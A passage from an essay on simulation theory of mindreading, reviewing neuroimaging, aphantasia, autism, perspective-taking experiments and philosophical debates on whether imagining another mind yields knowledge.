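Buckner and Carroll were more cautious. They admitted that "self-projection" and "simulation" were vague terms. They also noted that the scans came from different groups of people, so researchers would have to scan the same people doing every task to find out how much the activity overlapped.

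### Two networks side by side

Buckner's later work with colleagues went against his proposal. In 2017 he and Rodrigo Braga found that the default network in any one person consists of at least two networks, which sometimes run along opposite sides of the same fold of the cortex. Averaging across people had blurred them together. In 2020 Lauren DiNicola, Braga and Buckner gave the same people both kinds of task. Remembering and imagining the future mainly activated default network A, while thinking about other people's minds mainly activated the neighbouring default network B.

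Du, DiNicola and colleagues (2024), in *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals*, found the same division in 13 people. They drew each person's network boundaries from scans made at rest, and these boundaries predicted where the tasks would produce activity. Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, found it again in the side of the frontal lobes, where people's brains differ especially widely. They scanned ten people doing various tasks, for about six hours each. Averaging across the group hid the sharp boundaries seen in individuals.

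To find out what network A does, DiNicola, Ariyo and Buckner (2022), in *Functional specialization of parallel distributed networks revealed by analysis of trial-to-trial variation*, studied ten people who had already answered 180 questions in a scanner. Some questions were about the person's own past or future, and others were about the present or general facts. Another 238 people answered some of the same questions online and rated how they had answered them, for instance whether they had pictured anything or relied on their own past. The more a question led the online group to picture a scene and where things were in it, the more active network A was in the scanned group. The correlation was 0.61 for network A and -0.07 for network B.

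The relationship held even for questions that weren't about the person's own past or future. Relying on personal memories made little difference once the researchers accounted for scene-building. So network A seems to assemble scenes, whether or not people imagine themselves in them. Network B's role is less clear from this study. Its activity was only weakly related to thinking about other people, but DiNicola and colleagues hadn't designed their questions to test that.

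Other researchers see less of a division. In *The Functional Convergence and Heterogeneity of Social, Episodic, and Self-Referential Thought*, Wen, Mitchell and Duncan (2020) compared tasks including mindreading, remembering and finding one's way, and found broadly similar activity across the brain, with partial differences. *A network-level test of the role of the co-activated default mode network* (2023) reports no sign that the default network as a whole was involved in either remembering or social thinking. Both memory and mindreading tasks instead activated a network linked to planning and mental control. This finding is a reason to interpret any overlap cautiously, since two tasks can activate the same area just because both are difficult.

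The results from individuals are good evidence against a single network for self-projection, but much weaker evidence against simulation theory. If simulation means reusing mental mechanisms, someone who imagines a cathedral square should reuse mechanisms for seeing or remembering places, while the chess player should reuse her mechanisms for reasoning and deciding. Simulation theorists had no strong reason to expect these mechanisms to be in the same part of the brain. The split may also depend more on what people are thinking about than on how they are thinking about it. According to a preprint, *Parallel systems for social and spatial reasoning within the cortical apex*, thinking about people and thinking about places activate separate areas whether the task is to look, to remember or to use general knowledge.

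A better test would compare predicting a decision with making the same decision. Nadia could choose between two cafés on a wet day and later predict what Omar would choose on another wet day. If Goldman is right, the circuits she uses to weigh the rain against the coffee for herself should also be active when she predicts Omar's choice. They need not be active if she relies on a separate theory. Comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs, as Saxe and Kanwisher did, can't show whether people reuse their own decision-making.

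Amnesia provides a more direct test of whether building scenes is necessary. Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues (2007) studied two men who had lost their memory for personal events. One of them, K.C., also could not imagine his own future. Both did as well as healthy people on a range of mindreading tests. They had learned about people before their injuries, so they may have drawn on general knowledge. But if mindreading required the ability to imagine oneself at another time, K.C. should have done badly.

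### The temporoparietal junction

Network B includes the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. Researchers have linked it to mindreading more often than almost any other part of the brain. In 2006 Saxe and Lindsey Powell found that it responded much more when people read about someone's thoughts than when they read about someone's appearance or bodily feelings such as hunger.

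This seems to support theory theory. The area responds less when people read about an outdated photograph than when they read about a belief, even though they form beliefs and draw conclusions in both cases. So it seems to help people think *about* beliefs rather than have them, as one would expect of a mechanism that stores or applies a theory of mind. Simulation theorists can reply that, on Goldman's account, the simulator must also attribute the result to someone else and keep it separate from her own beliefs. The area might do either of these jobs while the simulation runs somewhere else.

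The temporoparietal junction may not be specific to thinking about minds. Jason Mitchell (2008) found that the right temporoparietal junction also responded when people had to shift their attention to an unexpected place. Later scans suggested that the peaks of activity for the two tasks are slightly apart, so there may be two neighbouring areas with different functions. In 2007, Ian Apperly, Dana Samson and colleagues reported that patients with damage to the left temporoparietal junction who made mistakes about false beliefs also made mistakes about out-of-date photographs. They may have had difficulty with any representation that conflicts with the facts.

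Activity in the same brain area doesn't prove that the same process is at work. Separate circuits can share one area, as Fleming and Dijkstra warned about imagery. Even a single circuit might serve a step that two different processes have in common, such as ignoring what is in front of one's eyes.

Researchers have had similar trouble with the precuneus, an area in the middle of the brain that is active in many mindreading tasks and during mental imagery. One suggestion is that people use it to picture another person's point of view. If so, it should be active when they judge how an object looks from where someone else is sitting. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a 2013 meta-analysis, found that the precuneus tended not to be active during these judgments.

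Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) asked adults who were blind from birth to read stories about characters who learned something by seeing or hearing it. The usual mindreading areas responded much as they do in sighted people. Bedny and colleagues took this as evidence against simulation, because someone who has never seen can't re-create the experience of seeing. The result is evidence against the view that people have to simulate the experience that led to a belief, but a blind reader could still simulate the belief itself. If a character sees that her car has gone, the reader can imagine believing that the car has gone and work out what to do next.

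### People without mental images

Most sighted people can picture an absent friend's face, but people with aphantasia have little or no voluntary visual imagery. Adam Zeman, who introduced the term with colleagues in 2015, estimates that 2 to 4% of people have aphantasia. It is useful to philosophers because people with it may have attitude imagining without imagistic imagining. Someone with aphantasia can suppose that the near café is closed and decide where she would go instead, even if she can't picture the café.

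Merlin Monzel, Kristof Keidel and Martin Reuter (2023) gave 2,232 adults questionnaires about imagery and empathy, and found that people with weaker imagery had lower empathy scores. But the empathy questionnaire asks, among other things, how involved people get with characters in novels and whether they imagine how things look to their friends, so someone who cares about and understands others might still score low because she doesn't picture things. In a second study, 112 people with aphantasia and 120 without it responded to situations presented in words or in pictures. The people with aphantasia showed less empathy only when they read about the situation.

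Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found the same pattern in physical reactions in 2021. They had 22 people with aphantasia and 24 people without it read frightening stories in a dark room, such as one about a shark attack. The people without aphantasia began to sweat slightly, while those with it hardly reacted. Frightening photographs affected both groups. Imagery therefore seems to help people respond emotionally to what they read.

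Aphantasia also affects how people experience fiction. *New aphantasia research sheds light on the role of visual imagery* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which readers with aphantasia found it harder to immerse themselves in a story and were less emotionally engaged, but enjoyed it as much as other readers did. They probably could not have enjoyed it without following what the characters wanted and believed. This fits Kind's view that the imagining that moves a reader to tears has a different function from the imagining used to predict a chess move.

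Fewer studies have tested how well people with aphantasia understand other minds. Monzel, Karneboge and Reuter (2024) found that people with aphantasia recognised other people's emotions as accurately as everyone else but took longer, possibly because they used a slower method that doesn't involve images. In *Unsupervised clustering reveals spatial and verbal cognitive profiles in aphantasia*, 45 people with aphantasia differed very little from 51 others on a set of tasks that included verbal and non-verbal reasoning. If people with aphantasia reason normally, they should be able to follow other people's reasoning too.

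Another possibility is that some people with aphantasia have trouble identifying their own feelings, a trait called alexithymia. This would matter to Goldman, who thinks people detect a feeling in themselves before attributing it to someone else. Monzel's group found more alexithymic traits in people with aphantasia. But Delem (2026), in *The Linear Relationship Between Visual Imagery and Alexithymia Breaks*, combined five studies with 1,478 people and found that the 147 with no imagery were no more alexithymic than people with typical imagery. Studies that group people with faint imagery with those who have none may therefore misrepresent both.

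People with aphantasia may have mental images that they aren't aware of, so findings about them don't prove that people can understand others without imagery. In 2026 Takamura, Coustaty and colleagues reported that people with aphantasia moved their eyes towards things they were asked to imagine, just as other people do. The researchers suggest that people with aphantasia either have reduced access to their own imagery or use other strategies that work equally well.

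In *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025) asked people to judge whether one word names a part of something another word names. People can often answer quickly by noticing whether the words are associated. This doesn't work when the pairs for which the answer is "no" are also associated, as "owl" and "tree" are. Many psychologists think that people then automatically simulate what the thing looks like. If people with aphantasia couldn't do this, they should have been slower in the harder version, but they performed like everyone else. That could mean that they simulate unconsciously, or that the task never required simulation.

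A decisive study of imagery would use a harder task than recognising an emotion, such as predicting what someone with a false belief and two conflicting desires will do. If people with aphantasia did as well as others and showed no sign of hidden imagery during the task, imagery would not be necessary for that kind of mindreading. If they did worse only when the situation had a complicated layout, imagery would matter for working out what the other person can see but not what they will decide.

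Neither result would tell us whether mindreading requires attitude imagining, because people with aphantasia seem to be capable of it. To test that, researchers would need to find someone who can't reason from anything she doesn't believe but knows plenty of facts about how people behave. If simulation theorists are right, she should be unable to understand people when they are mistaken, whereas if theory theorists are right, she might manage by applying a rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them.

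### Autism and imagination

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and relate to others, and often involves intense interests and a liking for routine. Philosophers have treated it as a test case since Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave autistic children the Sally and Anne task. Many autistic children also do little pretend play, and in 1979 Lorna Wing and Judith Gould listed imagination as one of the three main areas of difficulty.

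The simulation theorists Currie and Ravenscroft connect these facts by attributing them to an impairment of the recreative imagination. A child who has trouble re-creating states that she isn't in will have trouble both pretending that a banana is a telephone and seeing things as Sally does. Goldman, another simulation theorist, gives a similar explanation in terms of enactment imagination.

Leslie connected pretend play and mindreading differently. He thinks autistic children have trouble with the concepts of mental states, or with the innate mechanism that supplies them. A child who joins in when her mother talks into a banana has to understand that her mother is *pretending*, which requires much the same ability as understanding that Sally *believes* something. Both explanations therefore predict that the same children will have difficulty with pretend play and mindreading, so finding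 that they do doesn't favour either explanation.

In the early 1990s two groups of researchers, one led by Leslie, found that autistic children who failed false belief tasks could usually say what an out-of-date photograph would show. They could reason about a representation that no longer matched the facts, as long as it wasn't in someone's head. This fits Leslie's account well, but a simulation theorist would expect it too, since working out what a photograph shows doesn't require taking another person's point of view.

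The evidence on pretend play is more of a problem for Currie and Ravenscroft. Vicky Lewis and Jill Boucher (1988) found that autistic children played much like other children of similar ability when an adult suggested what to pretend. Robert Kavanaugh and Paul Harris (1994) acted out pretend events, such as spilling imaginary tea on a toy animal, and asked children to choose the picture that showed the result. Autistic children usually chose correctly. So they can reason from an imagined premise, which is the part of pretending that high-level simulation needs most. They seem to have more difficulty, or less interest, in thinking of something to pretend.

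Studies of drawing had a similar result. Fiona Scott and Baron-Cohen (1996) asked children to draw a person who couldn't exist, such as one with two heads. Autistic children found this hard, which looked like a failure of imagination. Hilary Leevers and Harris (1998) then gave autistic children partly finished pictures, so they had less to plan, and most of the difficulty disappeared.

Currie and Ravenscroft could reply that taking another person's perspective requires more than following someone else's game. A child who can imagine tea when an adult mentions it may not think to imagine what Sally knows. That is reasonable, but it changes the explanation. The child would then be able to simulate but fail to do so at the right moment, and prompting should help with false beliefs as much as it helps with play.

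*Episodic Memory and Episodic Future Thinking Impairments in High-Functioning Autism Spectrum Disorder* examined the link between imagination and mindreading in autistic and non-autistic adults. Participants described events from their own past and future, as well as made-up scenes. They also watched animated shapes whose movements suggested thoughts and feelings. People who were better at describing their own past and future were also better at interpreting the shapes, even after the researchers controlled for their ability to describe made-up scenes. The correlation was 0.29 among autistic people and 0.33 among non-autistic people.

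This is the kind of evidence that Currie and Ravenscroft need, and it also gives some support to Buckner and Carroll. But a correlation of that size accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between people, and it doesn't show which ability depends on the other. For example, someone with a poor grasp of mental states may describe her own past in little detail because she leaves out what she thought and felt.

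To support the imagination account properly, researchers would need to find that autistic people who have trouble with mindreading have about as much trouble imagining things that involve no minds, even when prompted. The conceptual account would gain more support from people who imagine freely and can say what they would do if they held a false belief, but can't use this to predict what someone else will do.

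### Misunderstanding in both directions

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that researchers have no good reason to assume, as both accounts do, that when an autistic person and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the whole problem lies in the autistic person. The two have different experiences and expectations, and each finds the other hard to read. He called this the "double empathy problem".

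There is some evidence that he is right about non-autistic people. Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles so that one seemed, for example, to coax or mock the other. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting animations by autistic people than those by non-autistic people. Autistic viewers, however, showed no advantage with animations by other autistic people.

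In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues reported that a story passed along a chain of people lost more details when the chain mixed autistic and non-autistic people than when it was all autistic or all non-autistic. That study had only 72 participants. In 2025, the team published a repeat with 311 participants, in which the mixed chains kept as many details as the others. This removes some of the best-known evidence for Milton's view but doesn't refute it, because people can repeat a story accurately without understanding the person who told it.

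Simulation theorists have a reason to take Milton seriously whatever they think about autism. A simulation works only if the two minds are alike in the relevant ways, so these theorists should expect people to misread anyone whose mind works differently. The confident woman and her shy friend each have to make corrections to predict the other. A theory theorist can say something similar, since a theory learned from non-autistic people will fit non-autistic people best.

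To separate these possibilities, researchers would need autistic and non-autistic people to predict the choices of both autistic and non-autistic targets. If autistic people have a general impairment of imagination or of mental concepts, they should do worse with both kinds of target. If Milton is right, each group should do better with its own. If simulation theory is right, success should also depend less on diagnosis than on whether the observer would have made the same choice in the target's place. For example, autistic and non-autistic observers who hate noise equally should both be good at predicting who will leave a loud party early.

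## Whether imagining another mind yields knowledge of it

Someone who hates noise may correctly predict that another person who hates it will leave a party early, but her prediction could be either knowledge or a lucky guess. Simulation theory is about how people form judgements about others, and a judgement can come from simulation without being justified.

Gallagher (2007), in *Simulation trouble*, doubts that simulation is reliable enough, because people differ so much in their motives, beliefs and desires that what I would think or do is a poor guide to someone else's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that simulation theory was never meant to establish whether such judgements count as knowledge. But Gallagher may mean that simulation can't explain why people usually understand each other. The encyclopedia answers that people perceive and reason in very similar ways.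 Two people looking at the same scene, for instance, will almost certainly have the same visual experience. It adds that people do make egocentric errors, as one would expect if they used themselves as models.

This answer only half succeeds. It shows that people have similar mental mechanisms, but Gallagher's list mostly covers the inputs to those mechanisms. Two people who reason in the same way will still make different decisions if one wants quiet and the other wants company. In *Empathy, simulation and narrative*, Gallagher (2012) adds a "starting problem", which is roughly that a simulator needs some idea of the other person's state of mind before she can begin. In *An Education in Narratives*, Gallagher (2014) recommends stories as a remedy for both problems, which simulation theorists can readily accept.

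How much a simulator needs to know about her own reliability depends on what makes a belief justified. Many philosophers think a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. On that view, a simulator can know what her friend will do without accepting anything like the Me-You Principle. Others would say she needs something like that principle as a reason to trust the method. Either way, it matters how often simulation gives the right answer and which people it gets right.

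### Imagining under constraints

A more general puzzle is how people can learn anything from imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines imagining as representing something without aiming at how things actually are. In the 2016 essay collection *Knowledge Through Imagination*, editors Amy Kind and Peter Kung ask how imagination can teach people about the world if it also lets them escape from it.

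They answer that people can constrain what they imagine. Kind describes two constraints. The imaginer should represent the world as it is, apart from whatever she is deliberately changing, and any further changes should follow from that one. When Sam wants to know whether the piano would fit where the couch is, he has to imagine the room and the piano at their real sizes, because he would learn nothing by shrinking the piano. If he moves the piano in front of a door, he also has to imagine that the door no longer opens. In *Why We Need Imagination*, Kind contrasts this with supposing, which is easy because it has no constraints. She regards imagining as a skill that people have to different degrees and can improve.

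The same constraints can apply to imagining a person. Suppose Nadia wonders how Omar will react to the news that the far café is closing for good. She should imagine him as he is, including his Friday habit and his sense of humour, and change only what the news would change. He will need somewhere else to go on Fridays, but his opinion of his boss will stay the same.

Nadia also has to be imagining Omar and not somebody else. Munro (2021), in *Imagining the Actual*, describes an estate agent, Peggy, who tries to picture a cottage she is selling so that she can count its windows, but mistakenly draws on her memories of a mansion. Munro thinks that she has failed to imagine the cottage, even if she believes she has succeeded, because imagining a particular real thing requires using stored information about it. He also argues that such an imagining needs to be accurate only about the question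 at hand, so Peggy could get the colour of the door wrong and still count the windows correctly. Munro is writing about mental images of objects, but both points seem to hold for minds. Nadia learns nothing about Omar if she draws on her memories of his brother. If she draws on the right memories, she can get Omar's exact words wrong and still find out whether he will be upset.

Constraints are harder to apply when imagining people than when imagining pianos. Sam can measure the piano, but Nadia has no such way to find out how attached Omar is to the café. She also has to work out how the news would affect him, which depends on how minds work. Simulation theorists can reply that her own reactions will keep this second step realistic if her mind works like his. But the students who mispredicted their own prices for a mug show that this doesn't always work.

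### Proposing and testing

Spaulding, in *Imagination Through Knowledge*, gives imagination a smaller role. As with Omar's walk, an observer who sees John making fun of Mary can imagine many reasons for it, from wanting her attention to distracting her while he steals her wallet. Simulation alone won't show the observer which reason is true, or when to stop imagining more. Spaulding concludes that people use imagination to come up with hypotheses but need other abilities, which she calls "knowledge-plus", to test them. These include general background knowledge, theories about the subject and ordinary reasoning. Knowledge-plus also influences which hypotheses people imagine, so few observers would think of theft first.

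Spaulding thinks the same is true when people imagine how to get a couch through a doorway. One objection is that they sometimes imagine only one way and simply believe it will work. She replies that failing to check an idea doesn't justify it. Another objection is that perception is also fallible but still gives us knowledge. Spaulding answers that people can't perceive whatever they like, and that perception has its own checks, such as the eye movements that gather more information about a scene, while the checks on imagination come from outside it.

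Spaulding's conclusion depends partly on a narrow definition of imagination, which covers forming images and similar states but excludes supposing and reasoning. But when the chess player simulates her opponent, she also uses her own decision-making, which is more than forming an image. Spaulding also accepts that simulation helps people compare how readily different states of mind would lead to the observed behaviour. That comparison is a kind of test, and Nadia used it to largely rule out the idea that Omar just wanted a quick coffee. So simulation can do some of the testing, though Spaulding is right that it can't do all of it.

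Timothy Williamson, who uses a broader definition of imagination that includes supposing, is more optimistic. He argues that imagination evolved because it helps people prepare for dangers and opportunities, which it could hardly do if it weren't fairly realistic. In Big Think's *Essential Imagination*, he says that knowledge constrains imagination but doesn't replace it, because people rarely have a formula for what to do in a complex situation. Nadia, for example, knows a great deal about Omar but has no rule for working out his reaction.

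Myers goes further in *Imaginative Beliefs* and argues that some imaginings are beliefs. In Myers's example, Madelyn imagines pouring leftover soup into a large container. In her mental picture the soup fits, so she reaches for that container. If she had noticed more soup in the pot, she would have imagined more. She can also infer from the picture that the container won't be full. Her imagining therefore responds to evidence, supports reasoning and guides action, as beliefs do. Myers also argues that such imaginings can justify other beliefs in the way that beliefs do.

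If Myers is right, Nadia's realistic picture of Omar's disappointed face could be a belief about how he will look. But his argument doesn't cover most of what happens in a simulation. When the chess player imagines that the knight is free, she doesn't accept that it is. Myers himself says that attitude imaginings can't be beliefs.

Kengo Miyazono and Uku Tooming make a claim that matters more for simulation theory, that imagination can generate justification and not just pass on the justification of a person's earlier beliefs. *Imagination Cannot Generate Empirical Justification or Knowledge* denies this for imagining both with and without imagery. In the chess example, the player has good reasons for her beliefs about what her opponent thinks and wants, but it doesn't follow logically from these that he will take the knight. She reaches that prediction by using her own decision-making to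 simulate his. If this is a reliable way to predict him, the simulation seems to have given her a justification she didn't have before. Spaulding could reply that the prediction is justified only if the player has some reason to think that he decides as she does. People who think reliability is enough will not be persuaded, but they have to accept that her justification depends on a similarity she may be unable to check.

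### Taking a perspective and asking for one

If imagining someone's perspective is a reliable way to understand them, people should probably become more accurate when told to do it. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) surveyed 336 people, about two-thirds of whom expected this, and then ran 25 experiments to test it.

In the first 15 experiments, people judged strangers. They tried to recognise emotions from faces, eyes or posture, to tell real smiles from fake ones, or to detect lies. Some got no instructions about how to do this, while others read instructions to put themselves in the other person's shoes "as if you were that person". Those who read the instructions reported trying harder to take the other person's perspective and took longer, but on average they were slightly less accurate, by 0.26 standard deviations. The results varied. For example, the instructions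 helped in one experiment with fake smiles.

In the next nine experiments, most people predicted what a romantic partner or someone they had just met would think of activities, films, jokes, artworks or opinions. The instructions again made their predictions slightly worse on one measure of accuracy and made no clear difference on two others. Eyal and colleagues estimate that, across all 25 experiments, perspective taking reduced accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations.

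The instructions did make people less egocentric in one task. Some participants also did Birch and Bloom's violin task, and those who tried to take Vicki's perspective thought it less likely that she would look in the red container, which only the participants knew held the violin. But moving away from one's own view helps only if the other person's view is different. A 1987 study by Stephen Hoch found that married couples would have predicted each other's opinions better by assuming that they agreed about everything.

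The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, including one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking what their partner thought of the statements. The partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to work out the ratings.

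| What predictors did | Ratings predicted exactly, out of 20 | Average error on a seven-point scale | Ratings they thought they had predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever they thought best | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Imagined a day in their partner's life | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

Other predictors could ask about only half of the statements, and they improved only on that half. More surprisingly, the people who had asked were not clearly more confident than the others.

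These experiments are strong evidence against popular advice, but much weaker evidence against simulation theory. As Eyal and colleagues point out, people without special instructions were also trying to work out what someone else thought. If people simulate by default, both groups were simulating, and the experiments show only that trying harder doesn't help. Many of the tasks also had little to do with high-level simulation. People usually recognise a frightened face without imagining anything first. Nobody can work out by reasoning whether their partner would like a year in London unless they know something about the partner's tastes. It would be better to tell people what the target believes and wants, and test whether imagining having those beliefs and desires helps them predict what the target decides.

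Two other findings suggest that people's own minds are quite good models of other minds. When Eyal and colleagues told some participants to assume that the other person saw everything as they did, those participants' predictions were not significantly worse than those of people without instructions. In a 2017 study by Haotian Zhou, Elizabeth Majka and Epley, people predicted someone's emotional reactions to a series of pictures much more accurately if they saw the pictures themselves than if they watched the person's face. Predicting from one's own reaction to the same pictures is what Stich and Nichols call actual-situation-simulation, so the result isn't evidence that anyone runs their mind off-line. But it supports the reply to Gallagher, because this method works only if people react in similar ways.

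*Through a Looking Glass Darkly*, a later review by Epley and Eyal, concludes that perspective taking probably improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances. The position effect may be one such case, since people predicted it correctly once they had enough help imagining the situation.

### Experiences unlike one's own

Sometimes a person lacks not only information about another mind but also the experience needed to imagine it. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Most bats find their way by making high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes, and no human sense is much like this. Nagel could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down by his feet, but this told him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He could manage self-oriented imagining but not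 other-oriented imagining. He thought a similar problem could arise between humans. He couldn't imagine the experiences of a person deaf and blind from birth, who presumably couldn't imagine his.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that ordinary lives contain such gaps too. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like, and she could not have learned this any other way. Tasting a durian for the first time is a minor example. An experience is personally transformative if it also changes what someone cares about. Paul thinks having a first child is often both. A woman who has no children can't imagine what it will be like for her, so she can't decide whether to have one by imagining the outcome and asking how much she would value it. If she tried to simulate a friend who has just become a mother, she would miss some of her friend's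 feelings for the same reason, and might also attribute the wrong desires to her friend.

Kind is less pessimistic. She argues that people can often imagine an unfamiliar experience by building on related ones, a method she calls scaffolding. The woman may have stayed up for several nights with a sick parent, been responsible for a small nephew, and loved someone so much that she worried whenever they were late. She can combine these experiences, strengthen some and take away parts that don't fit. David Hume similarly suggested in 1739 that a person who had seen every shade of blue except one could form an idea of the missing shade. Since Kind regards imagining as a skill, she can also say that one person's failure to imagine something doesn't mean nobody could.

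This seems right about many experiences, including much of parenthood. Paul could reply that the woman can't tell whether she has combined her memories correctly, because she has nothing to compare the result with. This is a serious difficulty, and people do base what they imagine on the wrong experiences. In 2015 Arielle Silverman, Jason Gwinn and Van Boven had sighted people try everyday tasks while blindfolded. Afterwards, these people judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than other participants did. They had learned what it is like to become blind suddenly, which is a poor guide to the life of someone who has had years to adapt.

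How well scaffolding works depends on what the two people have in common. It works best when the imaginer has had the other person's feeling before, but in a different situation or less strongly. The confident woman has probably felt intimidated, perhaps before an exam, and can start from there when she imagines being her shy friend. She will find it harder to judge how much the feeling matters to him compared with everything else he wants. If the other person has a kind of sensation that the imaginer has never had, scaffolding may not work at all. It isn't clear that any combination of sounds and touches would add up to a bat's experience, and someone who had only seen black and white couldn't imagine red by combining greys.

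But people can know *that* someone is in a certain state without knowing what it is like. People born unable to feel pain, for example, can recognise it in another person's face. Imagining a belief we don't share is often easier than imagining an unfamiliar experience, because we can reason from premises we think are false. So Nagel's and Paul's arguments limit how fully we can know another person's experience, but they give us less reason to doubt that we can know what the person believes or will do.

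When another person's experience is too different from their own to imagine, people can still ask about it. The childless woman can ask her friend what motherhood is like, although she can't ask the mother she might become. Asking several other parents may be the next best thing. In a 2009 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that people predicted their own reaction to an event better from another person's report of it than from a description of the event, though they tended to expect the description to be more useful.
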